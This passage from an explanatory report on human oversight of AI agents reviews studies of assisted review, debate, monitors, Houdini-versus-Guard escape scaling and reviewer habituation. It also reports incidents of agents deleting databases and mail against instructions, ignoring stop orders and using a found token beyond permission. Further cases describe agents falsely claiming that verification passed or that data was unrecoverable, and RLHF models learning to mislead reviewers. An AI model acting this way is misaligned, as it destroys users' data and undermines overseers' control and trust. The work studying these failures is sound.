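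Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on the tasks that the model got wrong on its own, the accuracy of groups of three people fell from 37% to 21% with the candidate answers, and from 36% to 22% with the smaller questions. When the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people rarely picked the right one.

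The tasks about agents' plans most resemble plan approval. Unassisted groups recognised 90% of the detailed unsafe plans, while the two assisted groups recognised 81% and 85%. Assisted groups did better on safe plans, so the help seems to have made people more willing to approve. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison does not establish cause. If the effect is real, average accuracy is a poor measure of an assistant, because it can stay the same or rise while reviewers catch fewer unsafe plans.

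### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant should perhaps not tell the human reviewer its own opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check factual claims in AI-written text. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 claims where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the AI.

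They then tried nine kinds of help on these harder claims. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations was the only kind that clearly improved their accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

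The best arrangement let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and sent the rest to people who saw its evidence. This reached 91.3%, better than the AI or the people alone. Shi and colleagues tried similar ways of choosing between human and AI answers across their wider set of tasks. On average, even the best rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever source was better overall. Routing by confidence also fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because no person then sees the case.

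When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75% to 83% and the evidence no longer helped. Showing people the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

For the clinic, these results favour an assistant that finds the branch's recent bookings and puts them beside step 7, without adding that the step looks correct.

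### Training models to convince, or to be checkable

A model's developers can also make its work easier or harder to check, sometimes unintentionally. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Although nobody had told the models to mislead, some learned to write programs that passed the tests people were likely to try but failed on other inputs.

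Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges, which became less accurate when a single consultant's arguments were selected for persuasiveness. Selecting both sides' arguments in a debate this way made the judges more accurate, because it helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer. Competition between the two sides may therefore reduce the harm that Wen and colleagues found.

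In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions that are easy to check, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, then trained in two roles, and in both it earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted. The solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

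Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same procedure can therefore produce very convincing errors. A model trained only to be correct also solved more problems than the helpful prover. The method needs known answers during training, which are not available for most plans.

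Later work has moved towards using debate in training. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less "reward hacking" (scoring highly without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose judging any such method by how much higher a system scores for telling the truth than for deceiving. This measure is better suited than the judge's accuracy to the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because a model learns from the difference in score.

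### When the system gets much stronger than its overseer

Most of these experiments tested one gap between judge and system. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it, and give each an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

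1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

A model's rating in a particular game also depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the rating stays flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. They fitted these curves for language models in four games: Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies; debate; finding a deliberately hidden weakness in code; and a war game. In debate, greater ability made the Guard a better judge but did not make Houdini more successful at misleading it.

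People might close a large capability gap in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. But every stage has to succeed. In a hypothetical game where the system is 400 points stronger but the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, oversight in a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages of 200 points each, the overseer has a 76% chance at each stage and a 58% chance of passing both. With four stages, the chance of passing all of them falls to about 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

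Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, the best such chain would succeed 52% of the time in debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in the code game and 9% in the war game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes these results and notes that all the rates fall further as the system grows stronger.

The exact percentages are probably a poor guide to oversight in a workplace. Language models played both sides, so the results don't reflect human fatigue or a reviewer's knowledge of the branch's habits. Each game also had a definite winner, whereas it may take months to learn whether a plan has worked. The debate game assumes that the two debaters actually oppose each other. The difference between games is more useful, because it shows how much the form of oversight matters. With the same gap in ability, the estimated success rate was more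 than five times as high in debate as in the war game.

### Finding the decisions a user should check

Debate needs a question to argue about, and an agent that has worked for hours may have made hundreds of choices without asking anyone. A helper could pick out the few that its user ought to see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test how well AI monitors do this in software projects. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

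- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to notice where the code settles something that the description now leaves open.
- In SilentSwap, the description stays intact, but the code contains five changes that contradict it and still pass the project's existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the agent's decision that needed checking.

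Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which reorganises the material before the monitor reads it. For a conversation, it groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, connects related groups, and links every item to its source. Ordinary software builds the graph using fixed rules, so no AI model can invent evidence at this stage.

The table gives averages for eight monitors, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Scores run from 0 to 1.

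| Task | Original material | With the graph | Best model with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find requirements missing from the description | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Explain the hidden changes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Identify the decision the user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

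The graph helped most with locating the changed code and much less with explaining what the changes meant. For three of the models, Sun and colleagues examined why the monitor had failed even with the graph. The monitor had the necessary evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the two tests on code, and in every failure in the conversations. Better search or a tidier display will therefore not fix most of the remaining misses, because the monitors had the evidence but did not identify why it mattered.

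These scores also come from examples in which the monitor had been told there was something to find. In a separate test, half the examples contained nothing that needed attention. On the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the cases that needed attention, but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16% respectively.

Even the more selective monitor could produce mostly needless alerts. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained a decision worth checking, then at GLM-5.3's rates the user would get 27 useful alerts, 152 needless ones, and no alert for the other 23 decisions. Given what experiments on approval prompts found about rare faults, users might soon start dismissing the alerts.

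Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with checklists and reminders to review its work. They ran each of five research tasks once with these additions and once without. In one task, Codex without the additions reported that its connection to an outside service had passed verification, although the tests had only reused a stored response. With the additions, it told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. These cases show what a useful disclosure looks like, but five pairs of runs are too few to establish how often the method works, and they do not separate the graph's effect from that of the checklists and reminders.

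### Who checks the helper?

Using an AI helper seems to leave the human reviewer with a similar problem. If the clinic's manager cannot judge the plan, the manager may not be able to judge an AI critic of it either, and a second critic would also need checking.

People can test an AI helper on cases with known answers, even if the helper is better than they are at finding faults. CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than most of the programmers who planted bugs to test it, but those programmers knew where the planted bugs were. The clinic's IT contractor could do the same by adding a false assumption about one site's clocks to a sound migration plan and checking whether the helper identifies it.

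A critic that finds all 100 faults planted in a test could still miss about 3% of similar ones, and may miss far more of a kind that nobody thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more serious on average than the mistakes ChatGPT makes naturally, and harder for people to spot. As AI plans improve, the remaining faults may be the ones people would not think to plant.

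The test also has to include the human reviewer. In Shi and colleagues' study, the assisted groups caught fewer of the model's mistakes than people working alone, which testing only the assistant would not have revealed. Employers would also need to repeat the test, because the assistance that at first helped participants in Jain and colleagues' study stopped helping as they gained practice.

The regress can also end in a fact that the reviewer can check without trusting any model, such as whether a quotation appears in the story or whether a web page supports a claim. The clinic's manager could check a warning about the branch's clocks by phoning the branch, but if the critic reports that the plan is sound, the manager can check only the critic's record.

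## Observation of people supervising AI agents at work

Usage logs, code-review histories and interviews cover months of real tasks with real deadlines. They show what people approve and how their habits change, but rarely whether the approved work was good, because nobody at work keeps a record of which plans were flawed. In an experiment, a researcher who plants a false assumption in a plan knows afterwards whether the reviewer should have stopped it.

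### Approvals and refusals in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex and review plans more carefully.

That may well be true, but a rejection rate is not a catch rate. If *p* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

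rejection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and a usage log supplies only the left-hand side. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user refuses 30 of the 1,000. The rejection rate is 3% whether or not the dangerous command is among the 30, so the catch rate could be 100% or zero. A perfect reviewer would have refused only one command, and so would have approved even more than 97%. Similarly, if 20 plans in 100 are faulty, 39 rejections could include all the faulty plans or none of them.

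The evidence that people review commands badly therefore comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, where the experimenters knew which commands were dangerous. Anthropic has published no such figure for plans. People also have reasons to refuse a sound plan. Reading it may remind them of a requirement they forgot to mention. Refusing it also only means waiting for another draft, whereas refusing a command halfway through a job can leave the work unfinished. The 39% does suggest that many users treat a plan as something they can still change.

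### Permissions given in advance

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have changed their settings to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two shares refer to all users or only to those with a rule.

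62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A company may believe that its engineers approve each action when many sessions run without approval prompts. Anthropic says that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

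Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. On its severity scale from 0 to 10, "serious" meant at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm was more common under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If the systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, the published rates would imply about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful automatic ones, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic does not say what share of each kind its systems flagged. The systems might flag a session because the checker had just blocked something, which would add many harmless sessions to the auto-mode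 group. The comparison is some evidence for auto mode, but it does not give the risk of an ordinary session.

### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

People's habits also change with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

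Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong, which managers would call supervision by exception. On this view, a user who no longer reads every command may still be supervising well.

The same figures are also consistent with neglect. A user who has switched off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one and has to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even while the user pays less attention overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next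 step themselves. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they supply such context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would call for more human input anyway. Users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, because the data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published it five months later. Some of these very heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

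To tell good supervision from neglect, we would need to know how often the agent went wrong in turns that nobody interrupted. The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on its own staff. From August to December, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is evidence against simple neglect, at least among people who build the product. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and it may miss the same faults the user misses.

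Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they did not. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards.

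The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these pauses it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it seeks approval for an action. This kind of oversight can work without a person watching, but only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. The clinic's agent had found a settings file that gives UTC, so it would have little reason to ask about the branch.

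### Seven months of code review

In open-source software projects, a contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, requests changes or just comments. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records of these reviews to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

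| | First tenth of reviewers' experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Between the first and second half of their own reviews, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

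Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, and the agents' changes did not get shorter. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

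The argument from comments seems weaker than they suggest. Reviewers often comment because they want something changed, so those who find nothing to change will approve and write less. Better code would therefore lead to more approvals and less commenting even if reviewers were just as careful.

The approval rates in the log cannot show whether the code improved or reviewers began to miss more faults, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones, and 22% of the changes are sound. They will then approve about 28% overall. If the sound share grows to 40%, approval rises to about 42%, and reviewers still catch 90% of faulty changes. But approval also rises to about 42% if the sound share stays at 22% and reviewers start to approve 29% of faulty changes, which lowers their catch rate to 71%.

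Yu and colleagues concede that they have no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved. Better code could also explain the link with experience, since some reviewers may have set the agents' tasks and learned to describe them more clearly. The median delay between a submission and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, and nobody measured how long people spent reading. It would help to record the defects later found in approved changes, and to plant a few faults to see whether reviewers catch them.

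### What developers say they do

Interviews can reveal what logs don't record, such as why someone stopped reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them Microsoft employees, in July and August 2025. The developers put most of their effort in before and after the agent ran. They wrote standing instructions, barred certain actions, made plans with the agent, split the work into small pieces and checked the results. Most of them rarely watched the agent while it ran.

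This is hard to reconcile with supervision by exception, since somebody has to notice the exception. The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that an agent that had gone wrong could not be corrected partway through, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. But their tasks were small and finished quickly, which made watching less necessary. People who leave an agent running for hours may behave differently.

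Many participants used shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests and then treat the code as a "complete black box", which is reasonable if the tests cover everything that matters. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

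Some developers approved work that they could not really judge. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked. For prototypes, developers were happy to let the agent run freely. They seem to have reviewed code most closely when they expected to be held responsible for it.

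A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing.

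About three-quarters of them looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read than to let it change things. This is a sensible way to decide what to check closely, but it depends on how requests appear. Step 7 of the clinic's migration would seem routine and expected, because it writes data that the manager has asked the agent to write.

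People probably describe their own behavior too favorably in self-reports like these. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior researchers measured in testers. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited through professional contacts and online forums.

Drawing on the interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn about some proposed permission systems that would predict a user's future decisions from past ones. If a tired user has clicked "allow" 200 times, such a system could treat those clicks as a preference and stop requesting approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related risk in training, where careless human approvals could become feedback that reinforces the behaviour they failed to stop. Both warnings are plausible, though neither group measured the effect.

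### A laboratory that preferred what it could see

The computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had an advantage over most workplaces because testing agents was its research. Even so, the team ran the agents on set tasks under fixed conditions and studied the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously.

In one task, the agent had to decide for each video frame whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. A simple method calculates the speed of the leg's tip, smooths out the noise and counts the leg as on the ground if the speed is below a cutoff of 20 millimetres per second. A trained classifier could also use the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames. The lead researcher was willing to accept a classifier, but the cutoff had a practical advantage because he could see it as a line on a graph and compare each decision with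 the signal.

A reviewer can sometimes make checking easier by asking for a method that is simpler to inspect, even if it is less sophisticated. The clinic's IT contractor could tell the agent to list each site's time zone in a short table and convert from that, instead of embedding the rule in a program. The branch's receptionist could then check the branch's time zone by reading one row.

Giving an agent more guidance also has drawbacks. In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with a detailed request than with a sparse one, but the detailed request cost more to run because the agent processed more text. The researcher had expected the sparse request to make the agent explore more and so produce more output. The project's supervisor also worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability.

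### Does relying on AI weaken the skill to review it?

The lead researcher could judge the leg plot because he knew how flies walk and how such an analysis should go. People usually gain this kind of knowledge by doing the work, and an agent does much of that work for them. Some of the difficulty is just unfamiliarity with the code. One of the 17 developers spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because an agent had written the code. A more lasting problem would be reviewers losing the skill or never acquiring it.

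Medicine has better measurements of this than software. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who perform colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, according to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the change.

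*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

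Random assignment stopped doctors from saving the difficult patients for the AI. But the study compares two periods without a group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. The drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues inferred that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but centres with unusually high rates in one period also tend to have more ordinary rates in the next. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from a single study that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

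A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
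|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI, once adjusted for differences between patients. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss, and a few of them did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase.

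Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be temporary. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking growths, and this habit could carry over to the next examination without AI. A developer who uses an agent every day and occasionally reviews code unaided is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

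Patients may still benefit overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Losing unaided skill does harm mainly when the AI is absent or wrong, but this matters for reviewers because their job is to catch the AI's errors.

The problem may be worse with agents than in medicine, because a doctor who uses AI to spot growths still steers the instrument and looks at every image, while a developer can hand over the writing of an entire program. There is little direct evidence, though. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents initially did better on their tasks but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about learners like these, who may never develop the knowledge needed to review code.

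Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and reserve work for them that keeps their skills in use. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, and a second look at long runs of approvals. They would show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, next to the defects later found in what they approved. Neither group tested its proposals, but the defect record would supply the information about quality that Yu and colleagues' study lacked.

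Practice also teaches people what to ask. A contractor moving appointment records by hand would have to find out how each site enters its times, probably by phoning the branch. Reviewing an agent's plan doesn't require that call. The clinic could have the contractor do a small migration by hand now and then, which would take a few hours but might keep them in the habit of asking.

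## Incident reports: agents that departed from what was approved

Suppose the clinic's contractor does phone the branch and corrects step 7 before approving the plan. The clinic still relies on the agent to follow the corrected version, because most systems don't force it to. The plan is text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation, and the model chooses each action as it goes. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such plans "advisory" in *From Plan to Action*.

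In several public incidents since 2025, an agent lost or overrode its user's instructions. Most of these users had given the agent a task and a limit, and had not approved a detailed plan. But an approved plan, like a stated limit, is only an instruction to the agent unless other software enforces it.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. After nine days, according to a press report reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to "freeze" the code, meaning nothing should change. He came back to find that the agent had erased the live database. The database had held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent told him that he could not roll it back to an earlier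 version, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software shortens the earlier conversation because the model can only take in a limited amount of text. Her instruction dropped out of the shortened version, and the agent began deleting old mail.

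Yue noticed the deletions as they were happening and asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by then. One of its commands was labelled as moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to restore some of them.

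The third case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder describes it in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to delete a storage volume to fix it. It found a token, which is a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too.

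Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. More than 30 hours later he still did not know whether anyone could recover the data, and customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. He restored a three-month-old copy. Railway eventually recovered the full database, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab.

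Crane says he created the token only to manage web addresses, and that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process made it easy to create one that was too broad. On either account, the token could already delete the database before the agent found it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its conditions arise. Here, the conditions arose when the token was created, well before the failure became visible.

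Crane also published what he calls the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. Replit's agent said it had panicked. Both agents wrote these explanations afterwards, when asked, so the explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong. Replit's agent was even wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Felder and colleagues cited an analysis of programming agents by Liu and colleagues, who have since extended it from 16,991 runs to 21,120. Liu and colleagues gave agents built on four language models real bugs to fix and a standard four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. They also tested the agents with no plan, and with plans that had phases removed, added or moved.

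They score each run on three measures: the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out (*P*), the share that it carried out in the right order (*O*), and a measure of fidelity that falls when the agent adds phases of its own (*F*). The overall score is

compliance = (*P* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has skipped two of the four phases, and scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. The score weights every phase equally, which would be a problem for the clinic, because an agent that skipped only the backup and carried out the other eleven migration steps in order would score 0.94.

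All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. They generally fixed even fewer when the plan was missing a phase, partly because one model sent badly formatted commands in 349 runs where the plan left out the reproduction test, and these runs broke down. Only two of the models followed the standard plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones. GPT-5 mini tended to follow it slightly less closely in successful runs, because it skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept to the plan on hard ones.

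Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. This might have helped Yue, whose instruction disappeared partway through the job, but a reminder is only more text, which an agent can still fail to follow.

The standard plan in these tests was also a general one that comes with the agent's software, so the results may not apply to a detailed plan that an agent writes and a person approves.

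### Departures that help

Some departures from a plan are sensible. Without a plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had missed with one. Much of this was luck, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the plan required a reproduction test, and the agent wrote an incorrect one and then kept changing the code to pass it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the answers in training, which would make skipping the test look wiser than it was.

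*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports "behavioral drifts" in 86% of ordinary runs on one set of programming problems and 78% on another. The term covers both breaking the plan and going back and forth between actions. In successful runs, the steps outside the plan seemed productive. Stopping an agent at every departure would therefore interrupt a lot of good work and produce a stream of mostly harmless requests, which people learn to approve without checking.

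The programming agents mostly departed from the plan in how they did the work, while Replit's and PocketOS's agents changed things they had no permission to change. It seems reasonable to let an agent adjust its method, for example by reordering its searches or retrying a failed copy, but to require it to ask before it uses a new password, touches other data or does something irreversible.

This rule would not have caught the shortcut in the fly laboratory, where the agent stayed within its permissions but used a method that made the result unreliable. When the method matters, the reviewer has to write it into the plan as a commitment, and someone has to check afterwards that the agent kept it.

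### Putting limits outside the model

Yan concludes from what happened to Yue's inbox that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. To enforce it, other software has to block the forbidden action even when the model attempts it. If Yue had given OpenClaw an account that could read mail but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted her mail after losing her instruction. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools, uses a language model to label what each tool can do, and then applies the user's rules. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, its labels for what the tool does exactly matched people's for 69%. An account without deletion rights is a cruder control, but it has fewer ways to fail.

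The limit also has to cover every route to the action. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but until the PocketOS incident there was no such period for deletions that a program requested directly. Railway also lets users review a group of changes before any takes effect. The agent bypassed both safeguards by sending its request directly. After Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which prevents an agent working on a test version from reaching real data.

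A *trial run* shows the effect of an action before it becomes real, so it can expose a fault that isn't apparent from the plan's wording. But the trial has to be properly sealed off. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, here the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the test area, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 working files. It also damaged the project's version history, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes as unrecoverable. A reviewer would probably have approved a step that read "clear the test area".

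*Staged execution* means doing a small part of the job, checking it, and then doing more. It limits how far a repeated error can spread, but gives less assurance if the next stage differs from the last. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, and the developer's first ten jobs had gone well before the eleventh deleted his files. Even if all jobs were alike, ten successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of about one in four, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

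*Renewed approval* deals with facts that come up after the reviewer has approved the plan. PocketOS's agent met a login problem that the task had not mentioned, and it should have come back with a question. But the safeguard fails in such cases if the agent alone decides which changes are big enough to mention. Software can compare each command with the tools and data listed in the approved plan, and pause execution if the command uses anything else. To do this, the system must have a record of exactly which version of the plan the reviewer approved.

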